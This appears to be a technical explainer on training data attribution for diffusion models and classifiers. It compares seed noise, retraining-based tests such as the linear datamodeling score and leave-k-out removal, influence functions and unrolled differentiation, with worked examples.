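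None of these measurements comes from an image generator. K and Søgaard used small image classifiers, as did Nguyen and colleagues, and the other two groups used classifiers, language models and, in one case, regression networks, which predict a number. Researchers who study generators mostly remove many images at once. Serrà and colleagues, for example, took the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest for each of 20 generated pictures, removed up to 40% of the data in total and retrained. They used six seeds and compared the changes in the pictures with those that followed random removals. Dai and Gifford retrained small diffusion models with single images missing, 385 models in all, but they used one training seed throughout, so they could not measure how much the seed matters.

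Diffusion models may well vary less between training runs than classifiers do, because separately trained ones often turn the same random input into the same picture. But their pictures can also stay much the same after 40% of the training data is removed, which suggests that a single image has a very small effect. That effect could be larger or smaller, relative to the variation between runs, than it is in a classifier.

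### Reusing the training seed

An experimenter can reduce the noise by training both models with the same seed. The two runs then share their initial weights and most of their batches, so their measurements tend to be high together or low together, and much of the variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two measurements across seeds, the variance of their difference is

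$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Independent runs have a correlation $\rho$ of zero. If $\rho$ is 0.99, 1,570 pairs can replace the 157,000 runs in each group. If training is fully repeatable, a single pair gives the exact removal effect for that seed.

The correlation is high only if the two runs stay close together. They separate at the first batch that contained the removed image, and from then on each step starts from slightly different weights. In a long training run, these differences can grow until the two models are hardly more alike than models trained with different seeds.

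A single pair of runs also shows only how removing the image changes the result for one seed. K and Søgaard's near-zero correlations came from comparisons of this kind, with the initial weights shared within each pair. An exact result for one seed may therefore be almost useless for predicting the result for another. Estimating the expected effect still requires averaging over many seeds, although pairing the runs can greatly reduce the computation needed.

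The narrow question may not have a single answer, though it sounds like the right one for a dispute about a released model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even if the original model is taken as given, the choice of data doesn't determine the model that would have existed without the image. An experimenter can delete the image, replace it with a blank, or leave it in place and give its loss a weight of zero, and each method leads to a somewhat different model. If the picture changes with some methods but not others, retraining gives a court more than one possible outcome and no way to choose between them.

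### A bad target, or one that is hard to observe?

K and Søgaard conclude that researchers should stop treating leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard. They argue that it makes sense only when training has one best solution, whereas a neural network can reach many different solutions. They also object that an image's effect depends on which other images are present, as with near-duplicates. Removing an image also changes every later step of training, so in their view the final difference does not measure that image's influence alone.

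The last of these arguments is weak if the aim is to find out what would have happened without the image, because the later changes are consequences of removing it and should be counted. The argument is stronger for someone who wants to divide a total among the images, since leave-one-out effects need not add up to that total.

K and Søgaard would instead judge attribution methods by whether they find examples planted to corrupt a model. That test has a known right answer and needs no retraining for each image. But an attacker chooses such examples for their strong effect, so a method that finds them could still fail on ordinary images.

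Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend single-example retraining under a heading that calls it "not broken, just noisy". They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes that distribution slightly, and an attribution method should predict that change, but it cannot predict the next draw. If the change is small and the distribution is wide, even a perfect method will show almost no correlation with single retrained models.

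They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They removed single examples, retrained with many seeds, and compared the results with those predicted by unrolled differentiation, which traces how a change in one example's weight would carry through every step of training. The correlation was close to zero across individual runs, but rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 90% with several hundred. The models with and without an example used independent seeds, so the result doesn't depend on pairing the runs.

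This is good evidence that single examples can have real and predictable average effects. But the case is very favourable, because the dataset has only about a thousand examples, and each matters far more than one photograph among 50,000 would. For a large image generator, the argument explains why a good method might look bad, but it is not evidence that any particular method is good. More runs would not solve the problem of duplicates either, since they would only measure more precisely how little each copy adds.

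K and Søgaard's own proposal to average over seeds deals with the noise in much the same way. Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further by considering more than the average. They define the influence of an example as any chosen measure of difference between the distribution of the measurement over all training runs with the example and its distribution over all runs without it. The difference between the two means is the expected leave-one-out effect. Other options are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other.

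Suppose that every model trained with a certain photograph has a loss of 5 on some generated picture. Without the photograph, half the models have a loss of 4 and the other half a loss of 6. The mean is 5 in both cases, so the expected effect is zero. But removing the photograph raises the variance from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two loss distributions is also 1, because every loss moves by 1. Training with the photograph made the loss predictable, which an average over seeds would not show.

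Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such examples in real training runs. In a simple regression task, removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the mean only modestly but made the models disagree much more with one another. Removing a different point shifted the mean most. The same paper has a theorem connecting influence functions to the distribution of training runs. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to pick out images whose removal would lower the variance with little change in the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

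The choice of measure also matters for groups of examples. When random subsets of the data were ranked by how much removing each one changed the results, the top 10% by change in mean and the top 10% by change in variance shared only 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for the digits, about what chance would give. The top 10% by change in mean and the top 10% by Wasserstein distance shared about half.

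A change in variance could matter to an artist or a court. If a generator reliably draws a particular character with one artist's picture in the training set, but only in some runs without it, the picture clearly had an influence. But changes in variance are even harder to detect than changes in the mean. For normally distributed measurements, detecting a 1% change in variance takes about 314,000 runs in each group, twice as many as detecting a shift in the mean of 1% of the standard deviation. Changes in variance are also harder to predict. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' wider comparison, every method except unrolled differentiation predicted them poorly.

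## What is retrained instead when removing one image changes too little to detect?

Removing thousands of images usually changes a model enough to stand out from the variation between training runs. Researchers therefore test most attribution methods by removing a random half of the data, the images that the method ranks highest, or a whole class or style. They hope that a method that predicts the effects of these large removals well also predicts the effect of removing a single image.

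### Random halves

The most common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced as a check on how well attribution scores predict the outcome of real retraining. For one generated picture, it works like this:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually with half the images in each.
2. Train several models on each subset with different training seeds, and average their measurements of the picture.
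3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the images in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual measurement, and correlate the two rankings.

If $a_i$ is the attribution score of image $i$, $S_1,\dots,S_M$ are the subsets and $\theta_k(S_m)$ is the model trained on subset $m$ with seed $k$, then

$$\text{LDS}=\rho_{\text{rank}}\left[\left(\sum_{i\in S_m}a_i\right)_{m=1}^{M},\ \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(\theta_k(S_m))\right)_{m=1}^{M}\right]$$

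Researchers then average the result over many generated pictures.

Suppose there are only five subsets, with these ranks:

| Subset | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.8$$

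A method with no information would reach at least 0.8 about 7% of the time, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings score that high. Real tests use more subsets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of CIFAR-10, and on each of 50 halves of ArtBench. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports tests of diffusion models with 64 halves. Even with 100 subsets, an uninformative method's correlation for any one picture varies by about 0.1 either side of zero. Averaging over pictures reduces this variation, but less than it would if the pictures didn't all share the same retrained models.

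Subsets containing half the images are a good choice for detecting effects. If each subset contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the images, the variance due to the choice of images is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest at one half. However, the test models differ from the model whose pictures need explaining, because they train on half as many images and sometimes for less time. On ArtBench, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained the full model for 200,000 steps and the half-data models for 60,000, so each image in a subset got about 40% fewer passes.

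### How high can a good method score?

Even a perfect method won't reach an LDS of 1, because an average over five training seeds still contains noise. To estimate a realistic maximum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used retraining itself as an attribution method. They trained a single model on each subset and used its measurement to predict that five-seed average.

This is a useful reference point, but it isn't a strict ceiling. The single model has noise of its own, which a method that predicts the average directly would avoid. If $\lambda$ is again the ratio of seed variance to the variance of the effects, and the single run is separate from the $K$ runs in the average, its expected correlation is roughly

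$$\rho_{\text{one run}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/K)}}$$

With five seeds and the $\lambda$ of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured for their CIFAR-10 classifier, their formula for noisy correlations gives a score of about 0.37 for a single real retraining run and about 0.77 for a perfect prediction of the average. A method that needs less computation could therefore score higher than a single retraining run on this test, and that would not indicate an error. $\lambda$ may be quite different for a diffusion model.

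### What random halves show about one image

A random half of 50,000 images leaves out 25,000, so one image makes very little difference to the LDS. Suppose one image has an effect 50 times as large as each of the others, whose effects are all the same size with random signs. A method that gets every other effect exactly right but gives this image an attribution score of zero would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with noise-free retraining, even though it would have failed completely for the artist who made that image.

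The opposite mistake is also possible. A method might give every horse photograph the same attribution score for a generated picture of a horse. If models trained on more horse photographs do better on that picture, the method will predict some of the differences between models trained on random halves of the data, even though it can't tell one horse photograph from another.

Near-duplicates create a different problem, because the attribution scores that match leave-one-out retraining differ from those that do best on the LDS. Suppose two photographs are interchangeable, and the measurement is 1 if the model trained on at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing either one from the full training set has no effect, because the other remains, so the correct leave-one-out score is zero for each. In random halves of the training set, the other photograph is missing about half the time, so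 adding one raises the measurement by 0.5 on average. The scores that best predict the measurement across random halves are therefore 0.5 each, and a method that predicted leave-one-out retraining perfectly could get a lower LDS as a result.

For attribution, 0.5 is arguably the more useful answer, but this advantage disappears in larger groups of duplicates. If ten photographs are interchangeable, only about one in 1,024 random halves of the training set omits all ten, so in a test with 100 subsets, every model will most likely have trained on at least one of them.

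### Removing the top of the list

In leave-$k$-out retraining, an experimenter removes the $k$ training images that an attribution method scores highest for a generated picture, retrains the model from scratch, and generates again from the same sampling seed. If the new picture differs from the original more than it does after removing $k$ random images, the method has identified images that jointly influence the picture. The comparison with random removal is needed because a smaller training set and a new training run can change the picture whichever images are missing.

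The number of images removed, $k$, varies widely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the top 2% or 10% of the data (1,000 or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10) and measured the change in loss on five generated pictures. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev and colleagues regenerated 60 pictures and measured the distance between the old and new pixels. In a separate experiment, they removed the top 200, 500 or 1,000 images and used the retrained model for only 100 of the 1,000 denoising steps, to test attribution scores meant for those steps.

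This procedure requires training a new model for every combination of image and method. To limit computation, Lu, Lin and colleagues ran it in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* only on the baseline methods with the best LDS in each category. As a result, methods that did badly on random halves were not tested on targeted removals, where they might have done well.

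Serrà and colleagues retrain fewer models by testing 20 generated pictures at a time. They remove the top-ranked training images for all 20, up to 40% of the data in total, and regenerate the pictures with one retrained model. Their six runs cover 120 pictures, so each method needs six new models instead of 120.

Serrà and colleagues use four similarity measures to compare each new picture with its original, both after the method's removals and after random ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a picture chosen from the method's results changed more than one chosen from the random results. If the similarities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 after the method's removals and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 after random ones, the method's picture changed more in 8 of the 9 pairs, and the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance. They judge statistical significance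 with the Mann-Whitney test, which is based on the same count of pairs and so uses only the order of the values.

The significance test treats the 120 pictures as independent, but each group of 20 comes from a single retrained model. If one training run is unusual, all 20 of its pictures may shift together. The effective sample size is therefore between 6 and 120, and the p-values are probably too small.

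Pooling also mixes the effects of different pictures' lists. For each picture, the retrained model lacks the 2% of the data chosen for that picture and up to 38% chosen for the other 19. Serrà and colleagues checked whether the methods were removing the same generally important images each time. For most methods, the lists for two pictures shared between 2% and 7% of their images, compared with 2% for random lists. This makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that a picture changed because of its own list. A stricter control would also regenerate pictures that weren't among the 20 and check that they changed less.

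The overlap also affects the comparison between methods. One method's lists shared 26% to 40% of their images, depending on the dataset, so it removed much less data in total than the others. This may be part of the reason its pictures changed less.

Unlike leave-one-out retraining, leave-k-out retraining can detect the influence of duplicates, because a good method will put them all on the list and they are removed together. But it measures only the combined effect of the images on the list. If the list is 2% of CIFAR-10, or 1,000 images, the same change in the picture could come from ten of them or from all 1,000. Including an irrelevant image lowers a method's score by almost nothing, but missing a relevant one can lower it much more. A method that finds nine of ten interchangeable sources may do no better than one that finds none, since the tenth is enough to keep the picture the same.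 The test also doesn't measure the influence of images below the cutoff, including those that made the picture less likely.

The choice of $k$ can matter as much as the method. Serrà and colleagues chose 2% because it produced clearly larger changes than random removal while leaving more than half of the data. They note that $k$ should ideally depend on the dataset and the picture. A picture that barely changes after the removal of 1,000 images might still depend on a group of 3,000.

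### Removing a whole class or style

Leave-one-group-out retraining removes every image in a category defined in advance. *GUDA* trained one model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten more with one class left out of each, which took about 207 hours. For each of 2,048 generated pictures, it compared a lower bound on the picture's log-probability under the full model with the same bound under each of the other ten. A faster method should give its highest ranks to the classes whose removal lowered the bound most.

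They couldn't retrain a large text-to-image model from scratch in this way, so for artistic styles they started from a released checkpoint of Stable Diffusion and trained it further on 60 styles. They then went back to the same checkpoint and trained it on 59 of the styles, leaving out a different one each time. They did this for 16 of the styles, which took about 43 hours in total.

Starting from a shared checkpoint makes the experiment practical and probably less noisy. But every model in the comparison has already been influenced by Stable Diffusion's original training images, so the experiment measures only what the later training added. If the original images included many pictures in a similar style, removing that style from the later training may change little. That result would not show that the generator could have produced the picture without ever seeing such work.

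Removing a style's images from a text-to-image model's training data also removes the prompts that describe the style. The reduced model's bound is then computed for the generated picture together with a prompt unlike those in its later training. The bound may fall because the images are missing, because the descriptions are missing, or both.

A clear group effect is still good evidence that the group matters, which an artist might want to know about their whole body of work. But it is weak evidence about any one image in the group. Dividing the effect of removing a CIFAR-10 class by its 5,000 images gives an average share, which may be far from the effect of removing any single image, especially if the images can replace one another.

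### Objections to the LDS

Serrà and colleagues decided against using the LDS because they think it has too many problems, though they cite earlier work for these and don't explain them. They call leave-k-out retraining "the only reliable way" to assess attribution methods for diffusion models. Other papers give more specific objections to the LDS.

The most fundamental is that influence may not add up. *Daunce* (2025), which uses the LDS itself, states plainly that it relies on additive attribution scores. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show what this leaves out. If any one of several sources is enough, the outcome is

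$$v=1-\prod_j(1-z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. If all the sources are necessary, it is $\prod_j z_j$. No fixed set of attribution scores can reproduce either function exactly, because the value of each source depends on which others are present.

Their alternative model of the outcome can include such combinations. On an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, its prediction error was 89% lower than an additive model's when both learned from about 1,000 of the 16.8 million possible subsets. But they had designed the task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, their method explained 67% of the variation between subsets, compared with 58% for the additive model. Neither experiment involved an image generator, so it is unclear how much accuracy an additive model would lose there.

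A defender of the LDS could reply that the additive assumption belongs to the attribution methods. Bae and colleagues use sums because most methods are additive. If the true effects aren't additive, every additive method will fall short of a perfect LDS, which correctly shows that its predictions fail. This seems right to me about prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which images caused the failure.

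Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effects, so predictions that are all ten times too large would get the same LDS as correct ones. *The Journey, Not the Destination* nevertheless describes the LDS as measuring how well a method predicts the exact magnitude of a change. An error in scale hardly matters for finding influential images, but it would matter a great deal for paying their owners.

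A correlation over a full ranking can hide mistakes at the top of the ranking. *GUDA*'s style experiment measured correlation over styles rather than random subsets. One method's ranking had a higher correlation with retraining than simple visual similarity did, 0.147 against 0.117, but the method identified the most influential style in 4.7% of cases, compared with 33.8% for similarity. Picking one of the 16 styles at random would have been right 6.25% of the time.

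Methods also risk being tuned to the test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that D-TRAK, an earlier attribution method for diffusion models, departs from theory in ways that were chosen because they raised the LDS. Some methods also have a numerical setting that works well only after being tuned against hundreds of retrained models. Anyone who could retrain their own generator that many times would have much less need for a method that uses less compute.

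The LDS also depends on the chosen measurement. In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) share Liu and colleagues' doubts about the denoising loss, but their main evidence for their own method is its LDS. With leave-k-out retraining, the experimenter can compare the pictures directly but has to choose a measure of similarity.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls the LDS and correlation with leave-one-out retraining "widely accepted", which is true but doesn't answer these objections. A better defence of the LDS is that once the models for the random halves exist, anyone can use them to test a new method or picture without further training, whereas leave-k-out retraining has to start again each time. Pooling weakens this argument for small comparisons. Testing eight methods on 120 pictures takes 54 new models with Serrà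 and colleagues' procedure, including six for random removals, while the CIFAR-10 test with random halves takes 500, each trained for half as many steps as the full model.

The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results for the same method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that influence functions identified images whose joint removal clearly raised the loss, but were poor at predicting the numerical changes after retraining.

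## How do influence functions estimate a removal without retraining?

An influence function predicts the effect of removing a training image using only the finished model. It first estimates how the best parameters would move if the image's weight in the training loss were lowered by a tiny amount. It then assumes that they would keep moving in the same direction, at the same rate, until the weight reached zero.

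Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel described them in 1974 as a way to measure how strongly one observation can affect an estimate. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) by showing how to compute them for models with many parameters.

### From a small change in weight to a full removal

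Training minimises the average loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ over $N$ images. To lower the weight of image $i$, subtract a small multiple of its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta,x_i)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0, this is the original training loss. When $\varepsilon$ is $1/N$, the image's term has gone completely. Write $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the parameters that minimise the loss at a given $\varepsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

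$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta(\varepsilon))-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta(\varepsilon),x_i)=0$$

The left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. At $\varepsilon=0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}-\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a model with a single parameter, the result is the slope of the image's loss divided by the curvature of the training loss. The slope measures how sensitive the image's loss is to the parameter, and the curvature measures how quickly the loss on the whole training set rises when the parameter moves from its trained value.

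Turning this derivative into a prediction takes two linear approximations. The first treats the path of the parameters as a straight line all the way from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=1/N$:

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)$$

The second treats the measurement $f$ as a straight line too, so that its change is its gradient times the change in the parameters. Together they give the predicted removal effect:

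$$\Delta_i=f(\theta)-f(\theta_{-i})\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)$$

If the generated picture is a copy of image $i$ and $f$ is the loss on it, the two gradients are the same. The prediction is then negative, which means that training on the image lowered the loss on its copy, as expected.

Without the Hessian, the formula would only compare the directions of two gradients. Koh and Liang show that this isn't enough, using a simple model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a certain test image of a 7. The full formula showed that many of those training images made the model less sure that the test image was a 7.

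The Hessian is also the main computational problem. For a network with 10 million parameters, it has 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it down by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors until they have a good approximation to $H^{-1}\nabla f$. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. They compute this approximation once for each measurement and reuse it to rank the whole training set, which takes only a gradient and a dot product for each image. Diffusion models need further approximations to the Hessian.

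The formula can be very accurate under the right conditions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one best solution, on 55,000 handwritten digits. For each of the 500 images with the largest predicted effects on one test image, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

### The three training points again

The training set of -1, 0 and 3 shows what can go wrong even under ideal conditions. The ideal denoiser can choose its output separately for each noisy input, so its output $d$ for the input 2.5 behaves like a single parameter. Up to a constant factor, the training loss at that input is

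$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j\,(d-x_j)^2$$

where $w_j$ are the same weights as before. The minimum is the weighted average, $D=2.85$. The weights add up to 1, so the curvature is 1. The term for point $i$ has slope $w_i(D-x_i)$, and because the weights already include the factor $1/N$, this slope is also the predicted change in the output. The exact change is the same quantity divided by $1-w_i$.

| Point removed | Weight | Predicted change | Exact change | Share recovered |
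|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.002 | +0.009 | +0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0.047 | +0.135 | +0.141 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.950 | -0.14 | -2.90 | 5% |

The formula is accurate for the two points that barely affect the output, but not for the one that determines it. It makes 0 and 3 look about equally important, although removing 3 changes the output twenty times as much as removing 0.

The error occurs because the formula divides by the curvature of the loss with all three points present, and the point 3 contributes 95% of that curvature. Removing that point leaves a curvature of only 0.05, so the output moves twenty times as far as predicted.

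Statisticians call $w_i$ the leverage of a point, meaning the share of a fitted value that depends on the point itself. Dividing the prediction by $1-w_i$ makes it exact. The equivalent correction for a model with many parameters subtracts the image's own contribution from the Hessian:

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}\left(H-\frac{1}{N}H_i\right)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x_i)$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on image $i$. This is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here. But the matrix is now different for every training image, so one calculation no longer ranks the whole set.

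Leverage also matters for duplicates. With two copies of 3 in the training set, the formula predicts a change of -0.04 for removing either copy, and the correction gives the exact value, -0.07. For removing both, the uncorrected predictions add up to -0.08, while the true change is -2.97. Dividing their sum by one minus the combined weight of the two copies gives the right answer, but this requires already knowing that they are duplicates.

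In this example the output is itself the measurement, so the second linear approximation causes no error. For other measurements it can fail completely. If the measurement is the squared distance between the new output and the original one, it is zero for the original model and can only increase. Its gradient there is therefore zero, and the formula predicts no change whichever training point is removed. Removing the point 3 actually raises the squared distance to 8.4.

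Scarvelis and Solomon obtain the same derivative from the closed-form score, without using network parameters. They describe a removal as a change in the mixture of training images, which makes the step $1/(N-1)$ instead of $1/N$. The difference between these step sizes matters with three points but is negligible with 50,000.

The example exaggerates the problem in some ways because it uses an ideal denoiser, one noise level and one denoising step. The result also depends on the noise level. At half the noise, the point 3 would have almost all the weight and the formula would recover less than 0.001% of its effect, while at five times the noise it would recover 63%. A real network also shares its parameters among all images and noise levels, so one image rarely supplies most of the curvature in any direction. The closest real case is probably a memorised image, which is also the kind most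 likely to be the subject of a lawsuit.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single best solution, that training has reached that solution, and that removing an image shifts it only slightly. The example meets the first two assumptions but not the third. Neural networks usually don't meet the first two, and sometimes they meet none of the three.

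A network can reach many different solutions with similar losses, and around any of them the loss is nearly flat in some directions and may curve downwards in others. Dividing by a curvature close to zero gives a very large predicted change, and dividing by a negative one gives a change in the wrong direction. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe the usual remedies. Researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. They also add a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping.

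Training also tends to stop before the gradient reaches zero. Koh and Liang tested this case with a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 steps, the network was still improving, and its loss had negative curvature in some directions. With damping, the predicted changes for the 100 most influential training images still correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. However, they retrained by continuing from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps, which favours a method that accounts only for small changes to those parameters.

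Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated this kind of test on larger classifiers. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the largest predicted effects. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, with the networks roughly in order of depth.

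| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The correlation also depended on the test image. For a test image with a median loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, widening the layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

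All the networks in the table used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. It adds curvature in every direction, much as damping does. In another test on the iris data, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But three of the five CIFAR-10 networks had higher correlations without weight decay.

These results are weaker evidence against influence functions than they look. Basu and colleagues also retrained by continuing from the finished parameters, for about 6% of the original training time. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But giving the original ImageNet model the same extra training without removing any images lowered the loss on one of their two test images by 0.679. They doubted that removing one image in 1.2 million could change the model reliably, and suggested removing groups instead.

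Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, reviewed these experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions. Bae and colleagues later listed the paper among studies showing that single removals are an unreliable test.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), by Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and others, argues that influence functions in neural networks estimate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes the result of adjusting the finished network to fit one training image less well, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training set and for moving its parameters far. Zhu and Cangelosi note in their review that influence functions may agree with this result even where they disagree with leave-one-out retraining.

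This makes influence functions more useful for finding mislabelled images, since an image that the network would fit much less well after such a small adjustment is probably unusual. It is less helpful to an artist, who wants to know what a network that had never trained on their picture would have generated. The adjusted network has still trained on the picture, and the penalties keep it close to the original network.

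### Following the image through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption that training has finished, because it follows the image's absence through every training step. Let $r_t$ be the predicted difference, after $t$ steps, between the parameters of a run without image $i$ and those of the original run. Both runs start from the same parameters, so $r_0=0$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the rule for updating it, which in this notation is

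$$r_{t+1}=\left(I-\eta_t H_t\right)r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x_i)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the training step), $B$ is the number of images in a batch, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The number $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains image $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first term carries the earlier difference forward and shrinks it wherever the loss curves upwards, because both runs are descending towards the same minimum. The last term adds back the image's contribution to the original run's update.

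Consider a single direction with curvature $\sigma$, in which the image's gradient is always $g$. With a constant learning rate, the average difference after $T$ steps is

$$r_T=\frac{g}{N}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^T}{\sigma}$$

An influence function would give $g/N$ times $1/\sigma$. The table compares the two multipliers for a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps. The last column shows the multiplier for an influence function with damping of $\lambda=1/(\eta T)=0.01$.

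| Curvature | Following the run | Influence function | With damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 1,000 | 91 |

The methods agree in steep directions, but the influence function's estimate is ten times too large in the flattest one because it assumes that training ran long enough to reach the minimum of the loss. Damping removes most of this error. Bae and colleagues derive this value of the damping strength $\lambda$ from the learning rate and the number of steps, which justifies a setting that researchers otherwise have to tune by hand.

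### Convergence without a single best solution

As $T$ grows, the multiplier for following the run approaches $1/\sigma$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks whose loss has many minima. If a training run settles into one minimum, $r_t$ approaches the influence function calculated at that minimum, plus a component along directions in which the loss is completely flat.

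The theorem requires the learning rate to fall towards zero in such a way that its sum over all steps is infinite but the sum of its squares is finite. A rate proportional to $1/t$ meets this condition. The gradients, curvature, parameters and $r_t$ must all stay bounded, and the gradients and curvature can't change too abruptly. At each minimum, every direction has to be either exactly flat or curved by at least some fixed amount, and the removed image's loss must have no slope in the flat directions. Gradient descent from any nearby point also has to reach a minimum quickly enough. These conditions are much weaker than requiring a single best solution.

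They tested the theorem on the small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions correlated at about 90% with those predicted by unrolled differentiation, and the two agreed more closely at lower learning rates. The measurements hardly depended on the flat directions, so the component that influence functions miss made little difference. This experiment compares the two predictions only with each other, so it can't show that either matches retraining.

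The theorem implies that influence functions don't fail just because training has many possible solutions. Each training run has its own influence function, which describes the minimum that the run reached. Averaging these functions over several runs estimates the expected leave-one-out effect. Bae and colleagues found that averaging over ten models considerably improved the LDS of influence functions.

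But the theorem doesn't help with large changes. The loss in the three-point example has only one minimum, and running gradient descent until it converges still gives -0.14 for the point 3. The theorem also describes the limit of very long training, and training has to stop before that limit for an image generator to be useful.

### Making it affordable

The update rule for $r_t$ needs little memory, but each calculation covers only one training image. This would suit an artist who wants to know how one picture affected many outputs. Ranking 50,000 images for one output would take 50,000 calculations.

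Running the calculation backwards solves this problem. The calculation then starts from the gradient of the measurement at the end of training and works back to the beginning, collecting a contribution for every image in every batch. One backward pass gives attribution scores for the whole training set, but it needs the parameters from each step in reverse order. For a model with 10 million parameters trained for 200,000 steps, storing all those parameters would take about 8 terabytes. Bae and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest model anyone had applied the exact method to had 300,000 parameters.

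Their own method, SOURCE, needs only a few saved versions of the model. They used six and divided training into three segments. Within each segment, they treat the average gradient and curvature as constant, so a formula like the one for $r_T$ can replace thousands of steps. An effect from an early segment shrinks in later ones, faster in directions where the curvature is higher. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function.

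SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions in all the paper's tests with a single trained model. The advantage was clearest when training was unfinished. In networks trained for only three passes through the data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at several points in training and ignores curvature, and SOURCE did better than both. SOURCE can also separate two stages of training, whereas an ordinary influence function treats the data from both as one dataset. It could therefore, in principle, estimate how an image from a generator's original training set affects a version later adapted to new pictures.

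### MAGIC and the fixed training seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, carry out the backward calculation exactly for much larger models. They save only a few intermediate states and recompute the others as needed. In practice, each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU.

MAGIC also changes what is estimated. It fixes the training seed and predicts what that run would have produced if some images had zero weight, so variation between seeds can't hide the effect of removing them.

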